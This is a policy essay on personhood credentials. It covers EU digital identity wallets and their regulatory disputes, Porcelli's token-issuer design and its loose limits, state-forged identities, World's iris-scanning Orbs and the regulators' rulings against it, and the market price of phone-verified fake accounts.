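Few EU states will meet the deadline for digital identity wallets. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) counted three of the 27 that had delivered one by mid-September. Romania is presumably among them, since Liang's *Europe's digital ID wallets move from pilots to public rollout* (2026) reported that its ROWallet launched at the start of that month. Germany's wallet, d-you, will follow on 2 January 2027 with around 40 partners, according to Liang's *Germany unveils national EUDI wallet 'd-you'* (2026). In Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026),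 the Latvian official Gatis Ozols says that practically no country will be on time. He adds that the European Commission is still working on the certification requirements. This may explain why his estimate is lower than Euronews' count, because residents can download an app before it is certified as an EU wallet.

The delay was foreseeable. Biometric Update's *Will the EUDI Wallet be ready in 2026?* reported that, a year before the deadline, the Netherlands had signalled it would probably miss it and Bulgaria had not begun work on a state wallet. In January 2026, the identity company Signicat estimated that 12 states were on track. An official assessment published by the Council of the EU nevertheless found "significant progress" on only one of 42 digital-policy recommendations, the wallet.

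Even where a wallet exists, many people don't know about it. According to Biometric Update's *Germany’s EUDI Wallet push highlights Europe’s implementation gap*, 51% of consumers surveyed in France and Germany had never heard of the EUDI Wallet. A site that required proof from the wallet in early 2027 would turn away nearly all of its visitors.

### What the member states fought over

From 24 December 2026, a site must register with a member state before it can request data from a wallet. The site then receives an access certificate, which the wallet checks before sharing any data. The European Commission also wants states to publish their registers in forms that people and software can read.

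An access certificate identifies the site asking for data, but doesn't show whether it is asking for too much. A separate registration certificate lists the data the site has said it needs, so a wallet can warn Alice if a shoe shop asks for her nationality. The Commission wanted to leave these certificates to each state. The Austrian digital-rights group epicenter.works (2026) warned that a site could then register in whichever state checked it least and still ask for data from wallets across the EU.

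The Commission also proposed adding a portrait to the required data. Henning (2026), in *Capitals at odds with Brussels over EU identity wallets*, describes minutes of a 6 May meeting at which most member states wanted compulsory registration certificates, and Spain, Italy, the Netherlands, Estonia and several others opposed the portrait. The Commission withdrew the drafts from the vote. Member states approved a revised version on 18 June, and the European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1731* (2026) followed in July.

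epicenter.works counts the outcome on certificates as a victory in *The Law Cannot Fix What Technology Has Broken* (2026). It will be slow to take effect, because wallets don't have to check registration certificates until 11 August 2028. For more than a year and a half, Alice's protection against excessive requests will depend on which wallet she has. The reference wallet already makes the check, as Porcelli notes.

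As a compromise on the portrait, states must provide one but may let people opt out, and it can become part of the mandatory data only from August 2028. Before sending the portrait, a wallet must warn its user that the site is asking for biometric data and get explicit confirmation. The site may keep the portrait only if it needs it to identify or authenticate the person, or if another law provides for this.

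A portrait would help an issuer check that the person holding the phone is the person in the register, but it would be a serious risk at any other site. A portrait signed by the state is more valuable than a selfie because anyone who gets hold of it can verify it, and a site's collection of such portraits would let its operator match faces with confidence. epicenter.works also points out that an employer or a police officer can pressure someone to press the confirm button.

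Pseudonyms matter most for counting people, and the outcome on them was poor. The Commission had drafted an article requiring sites to accept pseudonyms for logging in and to link the registration of each pseudonym to an attestation from the wallet. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which advises the EU's institutions on privacy, welcomed the article in its *Formal comments on the draft implementing regulation amending Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/848* (2026). But the wallet company iGrant.io's summary of the adopted text, *eIDAS - Registration of relying parties*, lists no such article. The July regulation also repeals one paragraph of the existing article on pseudonyms, though it keeps the duty to generate a pseudonym for a site that requests one. epicenter.works counts pseudonyms among its losses. Germany's first wallet will not support pseudonymous logins.

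The tracking dispute concerns the one-time copies described in the previous section, which stop sites from matching their records of Alice but let a site and the issuer identify her by working together. A study for Germany's consumer federation warned that sites receiving signed credentials could link a person's activity across services. Digital-rights groups quoted in Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) fear that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track. The Commission replied to critics by pointing to the legal ban on tracking. epicenter.works answers that technical systems protect rights only where "the architecture makes abuse impossible", and advises against using the wallet online wherever tracking is a concern. This advice is sound for sites that query the wallet directly. A personhood credential could avoid the problem by putting something between the wallet and the sites.

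### The Clear Human Web, step by step

Porcelli's *Clear Human Web* does this with a single token issuer that deals with the wallet, so sites handle only tokens. The scheme requires no changes to the wallet or to existing web standards. In a discussion paper, the Commission has already accepted that possession of person identification data would be enough to indicate a human being, provided that a limit prevents reuse.

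1. **Enrolment.** Alice's browser asks the issuer for tokens. The issuer, which has registered under the EU rules, asks her wallet to prove that it holds identification data without revealing any of the facts in it. It also asks for the pseudonym that the wallet generates for this issuer.
2. **The check.** The issuer verifies the state's signature and makes sure that the data is still valid and that the state has not revoked it. It records only the pseudonym and how many times it has supplied that pseudonym with tokens.
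3. **Supply.** The issuer blind-signs a fixed number of tokens, k, and the browser stores them. The signing key appears on a public list of issuers, so that everyone gets the same one.
4. **A visit.** Software in front of the site, which Porcelli calls the gate, tells the browser which issuers it accepts. The browser spends one token. The gate checks it without contacting anyone and opens a session, during which Alice can read freely up to a rate limit.
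5. **Expiry.** At the end of a set period, called an epoch, the issuer changes its key. Unspent tokens become worthless, and Alice enrols again.

Publishers go through a similar process. The issuer blind-signs the site's domain name, and the site displays the signature as a badge showing that someone with state identification vouches for the domain. Search engines and archives can sign their requests and enter by a separate route if the site allows it.

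Having one issuer also avoids a legal problem. If every site asked the wallet directly, every blog and forum in Europe would have to register. Porcelli argues that a site that only checks tokens does not rely on the wallet in the legal sense, so it does not have to register. The EU's specification for age checks supports this reading by making the same assumption, but the regulation doesn't state it outright.

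If the state only provides Alice's identification data, it cannot see her enrolment or her visits, as long as the issuer checks for revocation by downloading the whole list of revoked documents. If the state runs the issuer or obtains its records, it can work out who holds tokens and how often they collect them. It still cannot see which sites they visit, because the signatures are blind.

### Why the limit does not yet hold

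The proposal is meant to limit how often one person can appear as a new visitor on a site, but Porcelli acknowledges that the limit holds only once wallets restrict each person to one pseudonym at the issuer. Current wallets let a user replace a deleted pseudonym, and they must also allow several at once at the same site or issuer.

Suppose that a site accepts several issuers, that issuer i gives k_i tokens to each pseudonym in an epoch, and that Alice has m_i pseudonyms there. The number of times she can appear as a new visitor is then at most

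N = m_1·k_1 + m_2·k_2 + …

Porcelli's bound is this sum with every m equal to one. Nothing currently caps m. If the only issuer gives out 30 tokens a month per pseudonym, Alice can appear 300 times with ten pseudonyms instead of 30 times with one, and she only has to present her identification data once more for each new pseudonym. She could also install several wallets on one phone, each with its own pseudonyms.

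Limiting each person to one pseudonym would still let Alice sign a petition once for each of her k tokens.

The limit on automated reading is loose as well. If a site allows 60 pages an hour and 24-hour sessions, one person's software can fetch 1,440 pages per token, or 43,200 a month with 30 tokens. That would hinder a crawler copying the whole web, but not one copying a single newspaper's archive.

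The issuer could instead recognise the signed identification data itself, which it sees at each enrolment. Porcelli rejects this because it relies on the kind of linking that the design otherwise avoids. This method would also stop working when wallets begin to present each copy of the data only once.

An issuer that wanted to enforce a real limit now could ask for Alice's name, date of birth and place of birth and store a keyed hash of them, like the private issuer described above. It would then know who had enrolled, but the blind signatures would still hide where they used their credentials. This looks like a reasonable tradeoff for petitions and votes, although it creates a list of holders that a court or a thief could obtain.

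Porcelli's long-term version needs three changes to the wallet. The wallet first has to enforce one pseudonym per person at the issuer, because a zero-knowledge proof without a pseudonym would leave the issuer with nothing to count. It then has to replace the visible identification data with a zero-knowledge proof. Finally, it has to build a separate pseudonym for each site into that proof, which would remove the need for a token issuer. The wallet's technical framework keeps a per-person pseudonym as a requirement and describes it as necessary in the long run. The Commission has discussed it as a defence against troll farms, but no wallet has implemented it.

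### Second passports and invented citizens

Even a perfect digital identity wallet would repeat the errors in the government register it relies on. A person with two nationalities can enrol in both countries, and a site that accepts both credentials will count them twice. Some people can get a second credential without a second nationality, since Estonia issues digital identity cards to foreigners who have never lived there.

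People with more than one nationality could get a credential from each government, but this is a small problem. Hardly anyone has more than two or three nationalities, and getting another usually takes years or a lot of money, so nobody will create a thousand accounts this way. A city polling its own residents can choose to accept only credentials issued by its national government, and an international forum can probably tolerate a few double votes.

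Forged base documents are a more serious problem. Someone who has a false birth certificate or bribes an official can get a genuine identity card for a person who doesn't exist. A credential derived from that card passes every cryptographic test. Getting an extra identity is then as hard as deceiving or corrupting the enrolment office, which varies widely between countries and even between offices.

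Remote enrolment can lower that cost. Germany's draft law on digital identities would let a ministry approve new ways of verifying identity without a parliamentary vote. A panel of technical experts convened by the opposition Left Party warned that this could bring back VideoIdent, in which an agent checks a person and their document over a video call. German digital healthcare has phased the method out over concerns about security and access. Video checks are especially weak against AI-generated faces and documents, and one weak route into the register lowers the value of every credential based on that register.

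A state can also invent citizens deliberately. British police say two Russian military intelligence officers travelled to Salisbury in 2018 on genuine Russian passports, probably under false names. An intelligence service that can obtain two such passports could ask its interior ministry for a hundred thousand credentials. Printing a passport takes materials and a photograph, while a credential that exists only as data costs almost nothing to create. False credentials would also be easier to use than false passports, because nobody has to appear at a border to post online under an invented identity.

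Cryptography can't detect false holders added by a government, because the state's signature on their credentials is real. Porcelli notes that issuers can publish how many people have enrolled without naming anyone. Outsiders could compare that number with the adult population, which would expose a country that claimed more holders than adults. But a country with 60 million adults and 25 million real holders could add five million false ones, and the total would still be only half of its adult population. The check is weakest in the first years, when few people have enrolled and a government could add the most false holders without exceeding the number of adults.

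A site that suspects a government of issuing fake credentials can stop accepting that government's credentials, but this also shuts out the country's real citizens. Issuer blinding would make such a government harder to identify. In the EU, a site that accepts credentials from all 27 states relies on even the least careful state to issue them honestly. A site is safer accepting a short list of national issuers than a global one if a foreign government would like to sway its votes.

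### What each state can learn from use

A state is most dangerous as an issuer when it is notified each time someone uses a credential, which campaigners call "phoning home". The international standard for mobile driving licences, which many American states follow, gives sites the option to fetch the holder's data from the licensing authority's server. An authority that offered this option would learn that the holder had just proved her age, and to whom. The standard also lets the phone present signed data directly to the site, so the authority learns nothing at that moment. In 2025, American civil-liberties groups and security specialists called on states to rule out any design that contacts the issuer.

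British Columbia has shown that a government can issue a credential whose use it can't trace. Residents of the Canadian province can keep a Person Credential in an app called BC Wallet, which sends zero-knowledge proofs instead of the signed credential. Despite its name, the Person Credential is an identity document with a name and a date of birth, and it offers no pseudonym that would let a site count people.

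Utah has emphasized legal limits. A 2025 law describes digital identity as something that belongs to the individual and that the state may only endorse, and it limits surveillance. Law and cryptography protect against different failures. A legislature can repeal a law, but a law can forbid a site from demanding a name when a proof of personhood would be enough, which no proof system can do.

Estonia's state portal lets residents see which public bodies have looked up their data, so an official who snoops risks being caught. This is a good safeguard for tax files, which officials need to read. It suits personhood credentials less well, because a complete log of where someone used their credential is the record that the credential is meant to prevent. Access logs belong at the enrolment office, where they can show whether someone has searched the list of holders.

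China's system protects users' privacy from companies but not from the state. Chinese law requires most websites to verify their users. Under national rules in force since July 2025, people can choose to identify themselves to a state platform and receive a "network number" and matching certificate, which they can use to register with websites without giving each one their name. The Ministry of Public Security is one of the bodies behind the service, which gives the police a central point from which they could see where a person logs in. In 2024, Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, likened the draft scheme to fitting a monitor to everyone's online activity, in a post that soon disappeared from the social network Weibo.

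Governments can also use records they don't hold. If a private issuer in Alice's country keeps a list of holders, a court can order it to hand the list over, and a government with weaker courts can simply demand it. Alice therefore still has to worry about the state when her issuer is private, though nobody can force the issuer to hand over information it never collected.

A government can also take a credential away by revoking the identification data behind it. Porcelli accepts that governments would keep this power even in the long-term version of the scheme, because a proof of valid state identification fails once the identification is invalid.

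### Courts, elections and appeals

Supporters of state issuers usually reply that a democratic government is accountable for what it does. Someone turned away by a registry office can appeal, and someone who dislikes the whole system can sue or vote. A company's customers have the remedies its terms of service allow, plus those in general consumer and data-protection law.

Some evidence supports this reply. In 2018, India's Supreme Court struck down the provision that had let private companies demand Aadhaar authentication. In September 2025, the British government announced a national digital ID that would have been compulsory for proving the right to work. A petition against it gathered nearly three million signatures, ministers dropped the compulsory element in January 2026, and news reports in July said they had scrapped the scheme. In the EU, objections from member states forced the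 Commission to withdraw its rules on the portrait and come back with weaker ones.

But each of these remedies has limits. India's parliament amended the law in 2019 to let companies use Aadhaar again, with the holder's consent. The Commission and national experts drew up the EU's portrait rules after the European Parliament had finished its work on the regulation. According to epicenter.works, Parliament had given up its own safeguards because the Commission assured it that biometrics would stay out of scope. Elections do little for people who can't vote in the country that issues their credential, such as foreign residents, and nothing for users in a country like China.

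The argument therefore supports only some governments as issuers. It is strongest where independent courts can review both individual refusals and the rules of the whole system. Even there, courts may be too slow. If a state wrongly revokes Alice's identification data and tokens last a month, she could within weeks lose access to every site that requires them, while a court case may take years. A state could prevent this with a law that keeps a credential valid until the holder's appeal is over, unless someone has stolen it.

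## Biometric issuers

A biometric issuer doesn't need a population register because it recognises people by their bodies. It can enrol someone who has no papers, and it compares applicants from every country with a single list, so a second passport doesn't get someone a second credential. But it keeps a record derived from each holder's body, and if that record leaks, the holder can't replace an iris.

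The best-known biometric issuer is World, formerly Worldcoin, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded. The company Tools for Humanity builds its scanners and software, and a foundation in the Cayman Islands took legal responsibility for the biometric data in 2023. World's European base is in Bavaria, so the Bavarian data protection authority (BayLDA) leads its supervision in the EU. BayLDA (2025), the authority's decision against the foundation, describes the system in detail.

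### One enrolment at an Orb

Suppose that Alice goes to World for her credential instead of a town hall.

1. **The app.** Alice installs World's app, which generates a private key and a matching public key. The private key stays on her phone. She confirms that she is at least 18, consents to the use of her biometric data and gets a QR code.
2. **The scan.** She shows the QR code to an Orb, a metal sphere with high-resolution cameras that also record infrared light. Software in the Orb judges whether a real person is standing there and whether a contact lens is faking an iris pattern. The Orb then photographs her face and irises.
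3. **The iris code.** The Orb applies a filter that measures the pattern of light and dark across the iris, and reduces each measurement to ones and zeros. This throws away much of the picture, but two codes from the same eye remain more alike than codes from different people. The Orb signs the code and sends it to World's servers.
4. **The comparison.** The servers calculate how many digits of Alice's code differ from each code already stored, a number called the Hamming distance. Codes from two different people differ in roughly half of their digits. If Alice's code is closer than a set threshold to any stored code, the servers treat her as already enrolled and the Orb signals a refusal.
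5. **The credential.** If nothing matches, World stores her code for comparison with later applicants. It adds her public key to a list on a public blockchain and pays her some of its cryptocurrency, WLD.

When Alice visits a site, her phone proves in zero knowledge that it holds the private key for one of the public keys on the list, and it can add a pseudonym specific to that site. However, BayLDA found that World receives a user's network address whenever they use the credential. World could compare its records with the site's and guess which visitor was Alice.

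The Orb normally deletes its photographs. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes Before Your Next Zoom Call* (Torpey, 2026) reports that World now keeps a signed copy of the Orb image on the user's phone, where the app can compare it with a later selfie.

### Comparing codes that nobody holds whole

BayLDA reprimanded the foundation for keeping World's iris codes as plain text in one database until May 2024. World then replaced each code with two rows of random-looking numbers, called shares, and gave one share to each of two companies. A share reveals nothing by itself, but anyone with both can add them together to recover the code.

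The companies can compare a new applicant with a stored code without recovering it. A three-digit code shows how such a calculation can work. If the stored code is 1 0 1, its shares could be 7 4 9 and 4 6 2, because 7+4, 4+6 and 9+2 end in 1, 0 and 1. If the new applicant's code is 1 1 0, each company subtracts the numbers in its share where the new code has a 1 and adds those where it has a 0.

- The first company gets −7 − 4 + 9 = −2.
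- The second company gets −4 − 6 + 2 = −8.

The results add up to −10, which counts as 0 because only the last digit matters. Adding the number of ones in the new code gives 2, which is the number of places where the codes 1 0 1 and 1 1 0 differ. Real codes have thousands of digits, and the companies repeat the calculation for everyone enrolled.

The first version of this system gave limited protection. Both companies still received the applicant's new code whole. One was the foundation's own subsidiary, the other belonged to Tools for Humanity, and both used Amazon's cloud. World has since moved to three shares held by outside organisations, according to Damien Kieran, then its chief privacy officer, in an interview with Euronews (2024). The University of California, Berkeley and the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg run some of the servers, according to Biometric Update's *World pauses German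 operations for Orb update amid regulatory faceoff*. This is an improvement because a thief or a court would now have to deal with several institutions that don't share an owner.

### What outsiders can inspect

Outsiders can see some parts of World's system far better than others. Tiago Sada, World's chief product officer, said in an interview that "everything is open source and auditable" (Nusca, 2026, *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*), but in 2024 the foundation told BayLDA that its algorithm for producing iris codes was proprietary and not public.

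| Part of the system | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|
| List of public keys | Anyone can count the keys, but not tell whether a different person holds each one |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Anyone can read the open-source library on which World built them |
| Iris-code algorithm | BayLDA identified the standard method behind it, but the foundation called its own version secret |
| Orb hardware and fraud checks | BayLDA left these for a later audit |
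| Stored shares | Each holder can see its own share, which is meaningless alone |

World has continued to publish code, including a toolkit for zero-knowledge proofs described in *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs* (McConvey, 2026). But a user can verify a proof's mathematics much more easily than what happened inside the Orb. Published code doesn't show that the Orb in a particular shopping centre is running it. World uses a secure start-up process and signed software to prevent tampering, so outsiders have to trust whoever controls the signing keys.

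The uniqueness check wouldn't catch someone who stole an Orb's key and signed invented iris codes. A random code differs from every stored code in about half its digits, just as a new person's code would. The invented codes would therefore pass more reliably than the code of a real person trying to enrol twice.

### How often the check turns away the wrong person

Let f be the false match rate, the chance that the system confuses two particular people. If N people have enrolled, a new applicant has to avoid a false match with every one of them. Treating the comparisons as independent, the chance of a wrongful rejection is

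P = 1 − (1 − f)^N

An issuer that compares each applicant with everyone else needs a false match rate much lower than one in a billion. That rate would be excellent for a phone, which compares its owner's face with only one stored record.

| People already enrolled | Wrongly rejected if f is one in a billion | Wrongly rejected if f is one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 18 million | 1.8% | 0.002% |
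| 1 billion | 63% | 0.1% |
| 8 billion | 99.97% | 0.8% |

To keep the last applicant's risk of wrongful rejection below 1% when everyone else on Earth has enrolled, the false match rate per comparison, f, must be below about one in 800 billion. While the rejection rate is low, the total number of people wrongly rejected by the time N people have enrolled is roughly f·N²/2. If f is one in a billion, an issuer would wrongly reject about 160,000 people before reaching 18 million. If f is one in a trillion, it would reject only about 160 by that point, but about 32 million in enrolling the whole world.

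World builds its own hardware because of this arithmetic. Tools for Humanity argues that face recognition would reject too many honest applicants long before enrollment reached a billion people, and that irises contain enough detail to avoid this.

Earlier tests by others suggest that the argument is plausible. John Daugman, the Cambridge computer scientist who invented iris codes, reported in 2006 that 200 billion comparisons between irises scanned at the borders of the United Arab Emirates produced no false matches at a strict threshold. But that is too few comparisons to distinguish a false-match rate of one in a trillion from one in 100 billion. At one in 100 billion, a system with 8 billion people would wrongly reject about 8% of new applicants.

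India's identity agency published figures from actual enrolment in 2012, when its database held 84 million people. It wrongly flagged 0.057% of new applicants as duplicates and missed 0.035% of known duplicates. The first figure implies a false match rate of about one in 150 billion per comparison. At that rate, a system with 8 billion people enrolled would wrongly reject about 5% of new applicants. India also used ten fingerprints per person, so World has to reach a comparable rate with less information.

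Neither result measures World's system, which uses different cameras, a different algorithm and a different threshold. To measure its errors in the field, an auditor would need to know which scans came from the same person. The photographs are usually deleted, which protects users but makes this harder to establish.

World can reduce wrongful rejections by requiring a closer match before it refuses someone, but it will then miss more duplicates. If it missed 1% of repeat applicants and attempts were independent, someone who tried 69 times would have an even chance of getting a second credential. But repeated scans of the same eyes are not independent, and an issuer could notice a person who keeps coming back.

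The less an issuer knows about its holders, the harder it is to decide an appeal from an honest person rejected by mistake, and better cameras would not solve this problem. Indian officials can compare names, addresses and photographs to see whether two records belong to one person. World has no name for either person, and normally no photograph of the one who enrolled first. It can scan the rejected person's eyes again, but if they resemble a stranger's closely enough to cause a false match, the second scan may well produce another.

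### Eighteen million people, and who asks them for proof

World had verified almost 18 million people with Orbs by April 2026. This is less than 2% of the billion it aimed for after its 2023 launch, according to InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома. Стартап Сема Альтмана зі сканування райдужки ока скорочує працівників* (2026), which relays Business Insider's reporting. At that average pace, reaching a billion would take about 150 years. The article also reports that Tools for Humanity began layoffs in June 2026, after Kieran and its head of information security had left.

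World's app is much easier to get than its credential. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) notes that people still have to visit an Orb to get what World calls Proof of Human. The number of people with the app is therefore a poor guide to how many hold a personhood credential.

Several large services accept or display World's credential. Tinder users who have visited an Orb can get a badge on their profile, and *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* (Dina, 2026) also lists integrations with Zoom, Docusign and the login company Okta. In October 2026, World launched tools for banks and AI agents (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*), but Torpey points out that World named no bank as a customer.

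The first financial firms to try the Zoom product are also weak evidence of demand, because at least two of them profit if other companies come to believe World is becoming a standard. Pantera Capital led a $52.5 million purchase of WLD in July 2026, and Bain Capital's crypto arm bought WLD in the same sale and an earlier one.

The person holding a phone may not be the one who enrolled with it, so for Zoom calls, World compares the photograph its Orb took at enrollment with a new selfie and with frames from the video call. If all three match, other participants see a "Human" badge.

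This check goes beyond proof of personhood because it ties the face on the call to the person who enrolled. Unlike a plain credential, it could have made the fraud against Arup harder, since a criminal's Orb photograph would not match a deepfake of the finance chief. However, the badge normally lasts for 24 hours, and an employer can extend this to 30 days. Unless the software keeps checking, someone could pass with their own face and switch to a deepfake later. Colleagues on the call also need another way to confirm that the Zoom account belongs to the finance chief.

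### What regulators objected to

World has faced orders on several continents. They have different legal grounds, and a change that satisfies one authority may do nothing for another.

| Place | Date | Order | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | March 2024 | Stop collecting data | Poor information, data from minors, no way to withdraw consent |
| Hong Kong | May 2024 | Stop scanning | Unnecessary and excessive collection |
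| Bavaria, for the EU | December 2024 | Delete earlier codes, get explicit consent and offer deletion | No valid legal basis for keeping codes, no right to deletion |
| Kenya | May 2025 | Delete data collected in the country | Tokens induced people to consent |
| Philippines | October 2025 | Cease and desist | Tokens amounted to undue influence |
| Thailand | November 2025 | Stop scanning and delete data from about 1.2 million people | Scans in exchange for tokens |

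**Legal basis.** World asked Alice for consent to compare her code with those of earlier applicants. To keep her code and compare later applicants' codes with it, World relied instead on its "legitimate interest" in preventing duplicates, a ground in EU law that doesn't require consent. BayLDA rejected this because the law gives special protection to biometric data used to single people out. It ordered the foundation to obtain explicit consent for the storage as well. The foundation replied that a system based on consent would defeat its own purpose, since people could withdraw their codes and enrol again.

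Hong Kong's objection is more fundamental. If collecting face and iris images is excessive for the purpose, a clearer consent form doesn't help.

Kenya's High Court and the Philippine privacy commission both found that people who agreed to a scan in exchange for WLD tokens had not given valid consent. Biometric Update, citing El País, reported that some 400,000 people in Spain had their eyes scanned for tokens worth around $80. Brazil's data protection authority chose a narrower remedy in January 2025, banning the payments but not the scans.

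Paying people doesn't always make their consent worthless. Medical researchers pay volunteers to undergo procedures riskier than a photograph, but an ethics committee reviews the payment and what volunteers are told. At an Orb, the organisation that wanted the data also set the payment, and people who came for quick money had little reason to study what would happen to their iris codes.

**Deletion.** From 2 April to 8 May 2024, World let users delete their codes. It withdrew the option when it introduced shares, maintaining that these were no longer personal data. BayLDA ordered it to offer deletion for the shares too.

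This conflicts directly with the credential limit. If a forum bans Alice, she can delete her code, enrol again and return under a new pseudonym. However, World can cancel her old credential when it deletes her code, so she would never have two identities at the same time, and each new one would require another trip to an Orb. She could still sign a petition more than once if it stayed open for months, which is a serious weakness, but she could not run a thousand accounts at once. BayLDA's demand therefore weakens the system less than the foundation suggests.

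World's app asked people to confirm that they were adults, but Spain's regulator found that World had still collected data from minors. BayLDA's president, Michael Will, told DL News that many parents, especially in Portugal and Spain, were asking for their children's data to be erased. The company says it can't find a particular person's code. This is a poor answer to parents, because a new scan of the child at an Orb could find the matching entry, at least in the two-company system that BayLDA examined. BayLDA's *First results of the "Worldcoin" investigation* (2024) left complaints about minors to separate proceedings.

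### Whether a split iris code is personal data

World appealed the Bavarian decision, and the case was still under way in July 2025. Its outcome depends largely on whether the codes and shares are personal data. If they are not, the EU's data protection law gives people no right to have them deleted.

The foundation argues that an iris code has no name attached and that nobody can reconstruct an eye from it. It says that an ordinary photograph lacks the detail and infrared light needed to produce a matching code, so an outsider would need both an Orb and the secret algorithm. In its view, the system establishes only that a user is a person who hasn't enrolled before, without identifying them.

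The foundation considers the shares even further from being personal data. Its contracts prohibit the companies from merging the shares and set a penalty for doing so, and it considers it implausible that a hacker could break into several databases. It cites *Breyer*, a 2016 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, under which data might not count as personal if the law forbids identification or if identification would take disproportionate effort.

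BayLDA answers that EU law protects people from being singled out, even if nobody knows their names. World must distinguish a person from everyone else to decide whether they get a credential and a payment, and it uses the code to do this. It can make the same decision from the shares without merging them. BayLDA says the number of calculations has increased but the result "remains the same". It considers *Breyer* irrelevant because that case concerned temporary network addresses, while people keep their irises for life.

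BayLDA also doubted that the separation was real. Both companies had to follow the foundation's instructions, and the foundation could have waived the penalty for merging shares. Both databases were in the same commercial cloud, and a government could demand access to them. BayLDA noted that attackers had once stolen a master key to Microsoft's cloud, so breaking into several databases was more plausible than the foundation claimed.

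BayLDA's weakest claim is that World could produce iris codes from good photographs on social media. Visible light shows little of the pattern in a dark iris, and the foundation is probably right that most such photographs are useless for this. But BayLDA's case doesn't depend on photographs. Police could find out whether a detained dissident had enrolled by holding an Orb up to her face, even if nobody ever merged the shares of the stored iris codes. They would learn that she had a credential, though not where she had used it.

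Moving the shares to independent holders has made the dispute more evenly balanced. Kieran told Biometric Update that the decision concerned old processes that World had discontinued. Will seemed partly to agree, saying that the data are anonymous as long as nobody has all the shares and this is "really enforceable and really guaranteed". His comment is hard to reconcile with the decision, under which it is irrelevant whether anyone can merge the shares.

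In September 2025, the Court of Justice held in another case that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data for every organisation that receives them. Under that ruling, a university that holds one meaningless share has a good argument that it holds no personal data. The foundation's argument is weaker, because it set up the system to recognise people who return and it benefits from the result.

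The appeal has delayed the remedy because most of BayLDA's deadlines start only when its decision becomes final. World didn't have to stop operating in the meantime, but it paused its scans in Germany, describing this as a time for improvements. The scans had not resumed by October 2025, when epicenter.works' *Anregung einer amtswegigen Prüfung von „Worldcoin“* (2025) asked Austria's regulator to impose an emergency ban.

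Spain's emergency order could last at most three months. The Spanish National Court upheld it, according to the law firm Letslaw, and in June 2024 World made a binding commitment to stay out of the country. epicenter.works says this commitment lasts until BayLDA reaches a final decision, so World's appeal also prolongs its absence from Spain.

The penalties for disobeying all of the Bavarian orders total €440,000, less than 1% of what the foundation raised from investors in July 2026. BayLDA can still impose a separate fine, which could be much larger.

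### Palms instead of eyes

Humanity Protocol, another crypto project, recognises people by their palms. Its design starts with a palm print taken by a phone camera and adds a scan of the veins under the skin, which requires an infrared reader. Enrolling with a phone is far easier than finding an Orb, especially outside large cities.

But using a phone camera also moves the check onto a device that the applicant controls. An attacker could feed the app generated pictures of palms, much as Paul Moore's software imitated the EU's age-verification app. An infrared reader controlled by the issuer would make this harder, but it would require the special hardware and travel that the phone camera avoids. The false-match calculation is the same for palms as for irises, so the project would need an equally tiny error rate to enrol billions of people.

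Humanity Protocol has announced millions of "Human IDs" but has reportedly verified far fewer people. During its test phase, users could reserve an ID before scanning a palm. An ID reserved this way shows only that someone opened an account, and one person could open many. A site should therefore accept the palm verification rather than the ID, and ignore any total that combines the two.

### One operator and its token

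World's main strength is that its single list catches repeat applicants across borders. The single list is also its main danger, because no other issuer can take over if World turns someone away, and an error or a stolen key affects holders in every country at once. Distributing the shares among universities protects the stored codes but doesn't give the universities control over who can enrol, which Orbs count as genuine or which keys go on the public list.

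World could add false people to that list as easily as a government could add false citizens, and no one could detect them from the total, because only about 0.2% of the world's population is enrolled. Independent laboratories could test Orbs chosen at random, and a second organisation could approve each addition to the list. Neither measure would require World to collect more data about its users.

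The token makes these safeguards more important. BayLDA describes a supply of 10 billion WLD over the first 15 years, with the foundation managing 75%, mainly to distribute to users. Users receive some when they enrol and more at regular intervals. The independent companies that run the Orbs are also paid in WLD, according to World's website.

Paying people to enrol helps a credential spread when few sites accept it, which makes it of little use to holders, and sites have little reason to accept it until many people hold one. But the payments also reward anyone who manages to enrol twice, and they attract people who want only the money and may be willing to sell access to the credential afterwards. World and its investors benefit when the number of verified people rises, even if some of them aren't genuine, so they have less reason than a site would to look for duplicates.

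WLD has fallen by around 95% from its highest price, according to Torpey, so each token is now a weaker incentive to cooperate. If World stopped the payments, it would remove the objection that Kenya and the Philippines raised, along with much of the reason to enrol twice. World would then depend on people wanting to use the credential, and a badge on Tinder or Zoom may not be enough to persuade them to visit an Orb.

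## Platforms and device makers as issuers

Large platforms and phone makers could issue credentials without persuading people to visit an Orb or a town hall. Facebook alone had about three billion monthly users at the end of 2023, and most people who might want a credential already have an account or a phone that some company has checked. Other sites could rely on the company's check instead of asking for new proof. But most of these checks only add a price, usually a low one, to each extra account.

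### What an extra account costs

Most platforms text a code to a phone number when someone opens an account. Sellers with banks of SIM cards receive these texts for other people, and a University of Cambridge index tracks their prices for more than 500 platforms. The university's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that the average price in the year to July 2025 was $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the United Kingdom. Worldwide, a number that passed Meta's check cost 8 cents on average, and one for LinkedIn cost 11 cents. Numbers for WhatsApp and Telegram cost about a dollar, because other users can see the number and buyers need one from the right country.

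Some of these phone numbers don't work. The Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts and succeeded 21% of the time with one big provider and over 90% with another. If both charged the US average and kept the money for failed attempts, a verified account would cost about $1.24 from the first and $0.29 from the second. Much of the difference comes from the type of SIM. Many platforms recognise and block virtual numbers, but a number on a physical SIM looks like any other customer's.

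An honest user pays more for a phone number than an attacker does. The user needs a phone plan, while a seller who supplies attackers can spread the cost of one SIM across hundreds of platforms.

Sellers also offer older accounts. On 2 November 2026, one shop listed a new Reddit account at 9.3 cents and one registered in 2022 at 55.5 cents, according to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026). These are list prices, not tested purchases, but they are of the same order of magnitude as the Cambridge figures.

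| Signal | Cost to an honest user | Cost to an attacker, per account |
|---|---|---|
| Phone number | A phone plan, and a number that sites can use to match their records | $0.08 in Russia to $4.93 in Japan (averages, 2024–25) |
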